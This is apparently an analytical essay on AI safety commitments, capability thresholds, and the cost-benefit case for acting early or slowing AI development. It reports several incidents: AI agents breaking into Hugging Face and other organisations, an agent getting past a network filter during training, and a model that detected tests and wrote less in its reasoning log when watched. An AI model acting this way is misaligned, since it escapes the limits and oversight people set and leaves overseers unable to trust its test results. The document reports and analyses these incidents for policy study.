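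Both of these decisions concerned models that OpenAI was about to release, whereas GPT-6 Astra raised the question of what OpenAI could safely do with a model inside the company. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. After several days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

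On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. This is strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws. However, OpenAI ran the assessment itself, and its published examples cover only a few systems, while the definition requires many.

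### Was early activation warranted?

OpenAI was probably right to act before it had proof about Astra. If it had waited, it would have spent most of August developing a Critical model under weaker controls. The decisions about biology in 2025 are harder to judge.

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps novices with biology is a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices, using AI models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 novices who could use AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is statistically compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by almost 80% or nearly tripling it.

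The trial should still change people's minds somewhat. Its result is about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles novices' success rate. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of a doubling and a 70% chance of no effect should lower the chance of a doubling to about 14%. This is evidence against the fear behind the 2025 safeguards, but someone who would act on a 5% chance should still keep them. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it made its decision in May 2025.

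The trial provides little evidence about skilled users because its participants were novices. A trained biologist could already do much of the laboratory work, but might use AI to plan a project or work out why an experiment had failed. The trial also cannot establish what later models can do, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

The case for early activation also depends on how much computing power the safeguards use and how much legitimate work they block. Anthropic described the extra computing power its classifiers need as moderate and admitted that they might sometimes block legitimate questions. OpenAI's precautions in 2026 were more burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.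 Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards could also stop customers' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic also said that starting early would let it test and improve its protections before it needed them. But according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. A company can therefore announce a safeguard in good faith and still leave people unprotected. Starting early makes such gaps less dangerous only if someone finds them before a model is capable enough to exploit them or help an attacker do so.

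### When tests reach their ceiling

A conditional commitment needs a test that can show whether a model has crossed the threshold, and good tests are becoming scarce. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If a threshold were set at 40 hours, this estimate could not show whether the model had reached it.

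A perfect score on a test of dangerous capabilities has opposite effects depending on the burden of proof. If a company must prove that a model is safe, it applies the safeguard, which is at least cautious. But every later model will also get a perfect score, so the company can't use the test to tell when it needs a stronger safeguard. If the company must prove that a model is dangerous, it can argue that the test has become too easy to prove anything. In both cases, the decision depends more on the judgement of people inside the company.

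In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic continued to rate the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi observes that the definitions of Anthropic's thresholds had also changed from simple statements to more detailed ones, and calls the rules "serious but not literal". Detail can make a threshold easier to apply, but when a company rewrites a threshold as its models get close to it, outsiders have difficulty telling whether the company has clarified the rule or relaxed it.

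### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says this broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, promised regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, and required its leaders to approve major advances in capability. It also separated the steps it would take on its own from stricter steps it recommended for the whole industry.

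Anthropic's reason for the separation was that it could not commit to following the stricter recommendations alone. The cost-loss rule shows why a company might think so. Suppose a pause has a cost of 2 and the possible loss is 40. If the pause averts 80% of the loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is above about 6%. If rivals carry on and the pause averts only 10%, it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50%. A company that expects its rivals to continue can therefore sincerely oppose pausing alone and still support an industry-wide pause.

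This argument does not justify every part of the change. Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it first published the policy in 2023. It could also have promised to pause if its main rivals did, which would have answered the objection about acting alone. A pledge to pause barely constrains a company while its models are far from any threshold, but constrains it much more as they approach one. Anthropic dropped its pledge as its models were getting close, which gave outsiders a reason to doubt any company's promise about what it will do later.

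Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, included the new policy in a list of reasons to distrust the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including delaying Mythos and strictly filtering questions about biology. thezvi accepts that the losses were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. Amodei's examples are good evidence that the company will sometimes accept losses for safety, but they cannot show what it would do if stopping meant falling behind a rival, which is the situation the pledge addressed.

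The policy includes dates again because the new safety goals have deadlines. In February Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for bypassing its own classifiers that would perform at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and reports that the company finished on 6 October 2026. Meeting the goal almost three months early is a good result, but Anthropic chose the date itself, and the policy does not require the company to meet it before advancing capabilities further.

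### A threshold of two

The most important test in the new policy concerned the speed of Anthropic's own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated research in two ways. It could build a model able to replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" its models to improve as much in one year as they would in two at the normal pace. This doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and progress seems likely to become still faster if the trend continues.

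Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

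METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR calls an early-warning threshold. Both can be true because such a threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

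Both sides of a dispute over 1.97 and 2 would agree that Anthropic's research had sped up. If a normal year brings 10 points of progress, a factor of 2 means 20 points and a factor of 1.97 means 19.7. No existing measurement is that precise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has a margin of error many times wider than the difference between the two figures. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, a gap this small would presumably have triggered the safeguard, because the company could hardly have shown that it was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had no such burden of proof in 2026, so its researchers could reasonably lean towards "not crossed".

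Anthropic changed its position within a few weeks in the autumn, mostly in the documents it filed for its planned share sale.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards |
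| 9 November | Technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It does not consider this model to have met the threshold, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

Anthropic based its November determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The last two rows of the table therefore do not conflict. The policy sensibly allows Anthropic to act on expectations, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the company has done the research behind it. The policy was supposed to make arguments about timelines unnecessary, but its most important threshold now depends on a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

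Such a statement is more credible in a prospectus than in a blog post, because a company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. The risk of lawsuits also gives the company a reason to disclose even doubtful risks. That could explain a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, but it is a weaker explanation for a statement that Anthropic has already met it.

The determination does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, and assess its models' aims more systematically. It said it was still working out the implications. ETV Bharat reports that five days before the determination, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. If the pause pledge had still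 applied, Anthropic might have had to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work in August and September 2026, but mainly because their models had done something wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August.

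OpenAI said it slowed down mainly because of the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. It also mentioned rapid progress in its internal research, so expectations about future models probably had some influence. But it later linked the two-week pause specifically to the breach, and none of its reasons included a date for a future capability.

The breach also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's framework, which required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. At the time, OpenAI had never given a model that rating. The July agents caused harm during an internal test, before any release. In August OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that gave tools to its more capable models, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. A conditional commitment protects people only against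 the dangers its writers thought to include, and in this case the harm came from the test for a dangerous ability.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It later halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. Some press reports attributed this decision to the agent's escape, and others to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it gave outsiders no test for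 judging whether it had resumed too soon.

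## Acting late compared with acting early

The cost-loss rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government that hears of an imminent capability can usually wait, learn more and respond later. Waiting saves money if the capability doesn't come, but a late response usually prevents less of the harm.

### A two-period model

Suppose acting now costs 2 and gives full protection. An official who waits will learn for certain whether the capability is coming. If it isn't, the official pays nothing. If it is, a late response also costs 2 and still leaves a loss of 10. Waiting therefore costs 12*p* on average, and acting now is cheaper when

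*p* > 2/12, or about 17%.

If an unprotected event would cause a loss of 40, as in the earlier examples, the late response averts three-quarters of it. Being able to respond late more than triples the threshold for acting early, which was 5% when the only choice was now or never. An official who puts the probability of the event at 14% after a warning should act if this is the only chance, but should wait if the model holds, since the expected loss is 1.68 from waiting and 2 from acting.

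The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Average cost of acting now | Average cost of waiting | Act now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 2 | 12*p* | 17% |
| A faster emergency response halves the remaining loss | 2 | 7*p* | 2/7, or 29% |
| Half the early cost is recoverable after a false alarm | 1 + *p* | 12*p* | 1/11, or 9% |
| A late response averts only a quarter of the loss of 40 | 2 | 32*p* | 6% |
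| Waiting brings a fallible warning, not the truth | 2 | 0.2 + 17.4*p* | 10% |

An agency that acts early can sometimes recover part of the cost, for example by moving the staff it hired to other work. The more it can recover, the less a false alarm matters.

The last row drops the model's least realistic assumption, that waiting brings conclusive evidence. Suppose the official gets only a warning from a source with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. An official who waits for that warning will miss one real arrival in five, suffering the full loss of 40, and will sometimes incur a smaller loss by responding to a false alarm. The average loss from waiting is then 17.6 if the capability is coming and 0.2 if it isn't, so the official at 14% should now act at once. If waiting brings no evidence at all, the official has no reason to wait, because the decision will be the same later but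 the response will be less effective.

Officials also have the cheaper option of preparing. Suppose that spending 0.3 now on plans, legal powers and trained staff would halve the loss that remains after a late response. Preparing and then waiting costs 0.3 + 7*p*. This beats both acting fully now and waiting unprepared when *p* is between 6% and 24%, a range that includes the official at 14%. So people who disagree about whether the probability is 10% or 20% may still have good reason to agree on preparing first.

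### Option value and irreversibility

Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. In the basic model with *p* at 10%, an official who had to commit today would act, for a loss of 2. One who can wait has an expected loss of 1.2, so the option to wait is worth 0.8.

Two papers from 1974 developed the idea. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, when building would destroy the wilderness permanently but preserving it would leave the option to build later. They showed that if the planner expects to learn more about the land's value, a calculation that uses only today's average estimates will favour too much development, even if the planner isn't averse to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both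 arguments imply that an irreversible step needs larger benefits to justify it than a reversible one, but neither rules such steps out.

Option value is an argument for doing nothing only when doing nothing is the reversible choice. Once a company lets anyone download a dangerous model, nobody can recall every copy, so a regulator that waits may lose the option to restrict it. Spending can be irreversible too, since a factory built for a threat that never comes may be of little use for anything else. In 2000, Robert Pindyck described this conflict in environmental policy, where the sunk cost of cleaner equipment is a reason to wait and permanent pollution damage is a reason to act. Deciding which matters more requires estimates of the size of each and of how soon better evidence will arrive.

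### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a new technology early on, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem, and he recommended making decisions that people could correct cheaply once they discovered a mistake.

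A forecast that correctly predicts when a capability will arrive can still leave out most of what an official needs to know, such as which company will have it first, what people will use it for, and which safeguard will fail. Some of this becomes clear only when people can examine a working system. That is a reason to start early on measures that suit many different systems, such as reporting rules and inspectors, and to leave detailed technical rules until later.

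The International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 review by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described a similar problem that it called the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on little evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but by the time strong evidence arrives, it may be too late to protect people. Collingridge was worried about a technology becoming entrenched over years or decades, but the evidence dilemma can arise within months, before anyone depends on the technology, because AI abilities sometimes improve suddenly.

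Sarma and colleagues recommend contingency plans that specify in advance what evidence would trigger a reassessment, such as an AI system completing software projects lasting several weeks without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. They also distinguish policies that can wait from those that can't. For instance, governments can adjust programmes for workers after they see jobs disappearing, but planning for very early AGI has to start beforehand.

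Setting triggers in advance reduces later argument, but triggers have to leave enough time for the response, as do the early-warning levels in companies' policies. Sarma and colleagues say that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. People can also dispute whether an event has met the trigger, as happened at Anthropic in the argument over 1.97 and 2.

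### Quantum code-breaking

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used method of encryption, and other methods that protect most internet traffic. Nobody has built one, but attackers can steal encrypted data now and keep it until they can read it. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is already late. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the number of years until the machine exists. It has a problem if

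*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years, needs eight years to migrate to new encryption, and expects a code-breaking machine to arrive in 15. Records it sends just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 28, so an attacker who copied them could read them 13 years too early. Records it sends today must stay secret until year 20, five years after the machine arrives. Migrating faster can't protect today's records, since an attacker may already have them. The harm from delay is therefore irreversible, which an average cost doesn't show.

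Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are usually less urgent. An attacker can't forge one until the machine exists, so *x* is close to zero and the organisation only has to finish before then. The American deadlines fit this difference. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a June 2026 memo from the White House budget office requires agencies to protect their most important systems with new key-establishment methods, which set up secret communication, by the end of 2030. They have until the end of 2031 for signatures and until 2035 for their remaining systems. Khaama Press' *Elon Musk Raises Fears of AI Breaking RSA-2048 Encryption* reports that a roadmap published in October by NIST, the US standards institute, also has 2035 as its main target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has set 2031 for the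 highest priorities and 2035 for everything else. Google said in March 2026 that it aimed to finish by 2029.

Under Mosca's test, an agency that meets the 2030 deadline on the last day can keep its messages secret for ten years only if no code-breaking machine exists before the end of 2040. Nobody knows when such a machine will exist, so the agency should estimate the chance of one by that date and compare it with a threshold for moving early. That threshold is probably low, because much of the work of moving early is work the agency expects to do anyway, and little of it is wasted if the machine comes late.

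Estimates of *z* can change without any new hardware. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that a machine with 20 million imperfect qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 2048-bit RSA key in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than one million such qubits could do it in less than a week. A better method had cut the number of qubits needed by at least 95%, though even the smaller machine was far beyond any that existed. An organisation that had planned only around hardware growth would have overestimated how long it had.

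The main danger in moving early is choosing a poor replacement. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standards that had survived years of expert review, using about an hour of computing time on an ordinary computer. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a result that raised a milder doubt about two schemes NIST has already adopted, ML-KEM for setting up keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains that an unreleased Claude model found a quantum method that solves some of the underlying mathematical problems faster than earlier methods, but only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses, and that it is much slower than existing attacks at practical sizes. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics behind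 both schemes.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, still advised organisations to keep migrating. It recommended hybrid systems, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. It also asked NIST to prioritise more varied standards, even if they are less efficient. MeriTalk describes another precaution, "crypto-agility", which means building systems so that staff can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. Changes take years partly because many applications and devices come with their own encryption, and each needs a separate update.

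These precautions make early action easier to correct, as Collingridge recommended. A hybrid system is somewhat slower, but the old protection remains if the new scheme fails. Agility shortens *y* for every later change, including unforeseen ones. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to the new encryption, although the findings pose no practical threat today.

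At about the same time, a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA itself. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk repeated it on 29 November and that Germany's cybersecurity agency said the next day it was "intensively reviewing" the claim. Nobody had published any evidence for it. If it were true, *z* would be zero and a nine-year plan would be useless. A bank that gave the rumour a 1% chance of being true would have been foolish to shut down its online services, but it could sensibly have listed where it used RSA, which it needed to do for its migration anyway, and checked how quickly it could switch.

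### Two epidemics

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a strain of influenza that experts thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The programme began in October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, but the expected pandemic never came. Researchers later linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. They found about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or at least 400 in total, of which no more than a few dozen were fatal.

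These were serious harms, but they don't show that Ford's original decision was wrong. Roughly 100,000 Americans had died in the influenza pandemic of 1957. If a vaccine could have saved half that many people and its side effects killed 50, vaccinating everyone would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 0.1%. This calculation leaves out money and disability, but experts at the time thought the chance was much higher than 0.1%.

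The planners made a clearer mistake by failing to reconsider. By October the virus had had eight months to spread, but it had not been found circulating beyond Fort Dix. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating production and vaccination as one decision. Officials could have stored the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak. Waiting carried a risk, because a pandemic could have spread widely during the weeks needed to vaccinate people. But storing the vaccine would have avoided most of the medical harm, which came from the injections, and still allowed a fast response.

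Estimates from the COVID-19 pandemic illustrate the harm of acting late. Britain's official inquiry reported in November 2025 that if the first lockdown had begun on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July, a reduction of 48%. In May 2020, researchers at Columbia University estimated in the first version of their study that imposing the same restrictions one week earlier in the United States would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, or 55% of the total.

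Both figures come from models of events that didn't happen, so they are less certain than a count of vaccine injuries. They assume that people would have obeyed a week earlier, when fewer had died and the danger was harder to believe. The general result is hard to dispute, though, because infections were growing exponentially. If cases double every three and a half days, a government that waits a week faces four times as many. The inquiry also thought that milder measures, taken early enough, might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary. A late response can therefore cost more and prevent less than an early one, whereas the two-period model gives both a cost of 2. If the late response cost 8, the threshold for acting now would fall from 17% to 11%.

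The two cases don't establish a general ratio between the harm from a false alarm and the harm from delay, because people remember both for going badly wrong and each outcome depended on the particular disease. They do show that how fast a threat grows matters at least as much as how likely it is, since a week's delay hardly matters for a threat that doubles every ten years.

### Whether to slow AI development now

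By November 2026, several people close to the leading AI companies thought governments and developers should slow down before anyone had proved that the next models were dangerous, but they disagreed about how much. Dario Amodei wanted a slower pace but no pause, while Paul Christiano wanted companies to stop improving their methods until they could protect those methods.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains why he opposed a pause in 2023 but now wants to slow down. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have learned little from an extra year with them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show deception and uncontrolled behaviour, so researchers have something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly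 reduce the risk. This is a value-of-information argument, in which slowing down is worth more when people will learn something from the time gained.

Amodei changed his mind about urgency because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because he rejected the pause proposed in 2023, he is a more persuasive advocate for delay now than someone who has always wanted it. But he also runs a company that would benefit if everyone slowed down while it was near the front.

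The delays Anthropic introduced in November were much shorter than a year or two. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it postponed the first stage of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from improving its models to safety work. It also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research on the next one. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait would add at most 8% to each cycle, and 60 to 90 days would add a third to a half. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

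Christiano's case for acting early depends on what will happen if companies try to slow down later. In an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was nearer 10% than 1%. If a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, he said, there was a good chance that someone would steal it or the methods behind it. Waiting would then be too risky for the company, because the thief would go ahead. He therefore wants companies to improve their security and risk management while a delay still has few drawbacks.

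The 10% figure is a personal judgement. In the lectures published by Christiano and Wiblin, Christiano says that such numbers are not based on a quantitative model or a set of similar cases. A 10% risk is also too low to justify immediate action in the basic two-period model, where the threshold is 17%. His argument depends on the claim that braking late would fail. If a late response averts only a quarter of the loss, the threshold falls to 6%, and a 10% risk is enough. The model's costs are invented, but the comparison shows that someone could accept Christiano's probability and still oppose him if they were confident that companies could stop in time.

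In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate published by Shapira, cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman argues that AI will cause smaller disasters before it can cause extinction, and that people will then have chances to learn from them and stop. Shapira replies that he sees no one ready to press a stop button. The Hugging Face breach gives each of them some support, since it led OpenAI to pause some of its work, but the government's main response was a voluntary accord. Korman's argument also requires a small failure to come well before a large one, which is less likely if AI research is accelerating.

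People may also learn less from waiting than they expect. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote much less in its reasoning log when it learned that someone was reading the log. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, good results are weak evidence that it is safe. Longer testing would then reduce the uncertainty only if researchers also found better tests.

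#### Lost benefits

Opponents of a pause point out that delay would lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Amodei makes the same point in his essay, mentioning that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.7% of a world population of a little over 8 billion. Even if superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would be worthwhile, counting only people alive today, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a cut of 0.07 points would be enough. So the lost benefits are a good objection to a short delay only if it wouldn't really reduce the risk.

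The costs of pausing matter much more if the pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress has depended on enormous investment, that investors are easily frightened, and that a pause would probably end the boom. Progress would then depend on slow improvements in computer chips. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone now alive would eventually die. On this view, a pause is the irreversible step, so option value favours continuing.

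KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little, and that a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares people who refuse to pause for fear that it would last that long to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

If a permanent halt were as bad as extinction, a pause with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than five percentage points. That is a demanding test, so much depends on who is right about the 5%. Past downturns give Grace's view some support. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and both times it recovered, though this took years. Companies and governments now know much better what the technology can do, so it is harder to imagine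 them all giving up on it. But nobody has deliberately stopped an industry of this size and then tried to restart it. Supporters of a pause could reduce the worry by setting an expiry date or stating a condition for ending the pause.

#### Rivals

The objection that rivals may not hold back is harder to answer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Rodriguez describes the same difficulty among companies, where one that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to those that don't, so none wants to be the first to hold back.

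How long the United States could slow down and still keep its lead depends on how Chinese companies keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that withholding finished models from the public might even preserve it.

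That usefully corrects the assumption that China would carry on at full speed. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but even if the American lead is 13 to 14 months, the more generous estimate, a one-year standstill would use up most of it and a two-year standstill would exceed it. A partial slowdown would use it up more gradually. The estimate also assumes that Chinese companies cannot steal the most advanced models. Christiano fears such theft, so better security has to come before the slowdown or alongside it.

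Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the necessary slowdown will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He treats the pause as reversible, and if the talks failed, the United States would mainly lose the part of its lead that it used up while negotiating.

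The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes asking companies and countries to stop alone, according to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, is summarizing a position he disagrees with. In his summary, Alexander argues that a global pause probably won't happen, and that the next best hope is for people who care about safety to work at the leading companies. Alexander thinks that if they all left, a pause might become more likely, but things would go worse without one.

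Suppose, as a made-up example, that a global pause is 10% likely, and that a good outcome is 90% likely with a pause and 60% likely without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 63%. If stopping unilaterally doubles the chance of a pause to 20% but lowers the chance of a good outcome without one to 50%, the overall chance falls to 58%. Stopping helps only if the chance of a good outcome without a pause stays above about 56%. The two sides would need to know these quantities, but nobody can measure them to within a few points, which may be why people with similar fears still disagree about whether to resign.

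#### What to prepare in the meantime

Some measures are worthwhile under almost all of these views. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security company Gladstone AI, don't expect a treaty soon. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they predict that an AI accident will eventually kill many people and that the American and Chinese leaders will then want to stop quickly. Neither country could currently confirm that the other had stopped, so the Harrises want the United States to develop verification and enforcement methods now.

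In the two-period model, research on verification is a cheap preparation that reduces the loss from responding late. People can support it without believing that superintelligence will arrive by 2027. Korman should want it because he expects to stop AI after a warning, and Christiano because he doubts that anyone can. However, a government that funds this research can claim to be acting while it puts off deciding whether to slow AI down, and if AI develops as fast as Christiano fears, the verification tools may not be ready in time.

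### Planning across broad timelines

In the essay published by Forethought, Toby Ord argues that nobody should choose a single timeline and plan around it, because experts disagree too much and many of them are individually very uncertain. He warns ministers against two mistakes. The first is to hear that several dates are credible and pick the most convenient one, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and assumes that it won't. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord thinks this is very unlikely to happen until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude emergency measures will be left.

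If Ord is right, the basic two-period model overstates the value of waiting, because the conclusive evidence would arrive too late to use. He recommends that governments, universities and charities hedge rather than put all their resources into preparing for the earliest date. They would give early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if it happens early.

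Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, and that effort does twice as much good in that case because so few others are ready. If the benefit of spending on each case grows with the logarithm of the amount, the best share of the budget for the early case is (0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), or one-third, which is more than its 20% probability. The other two-thirds should go to preparing for AI that arrives later.

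Ord suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone too far in the other direction. They spend a lot of effort on the next two or three years and may be neglecting projects that take longer, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation. Giving What We Can, the charity he co-founded in 2009 to encourage large donations, has grown to more than 10,000 members in 17 years. He estimates that it has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. A project like that has little value if AI transforms the world in 2028, but it could be among the best choices if that happens in 2040.

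Plans for a later date also have to suit a different world. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the United States will probably have a different president, and there may be different leading companies, more Chinese chips and much stronger public feeling about lost jobs. A law written around today's companies and training methods may be useless by then. Ord would therefore put less effort into winning over the people currently in power, and would be more open to ideas that governments reject today.

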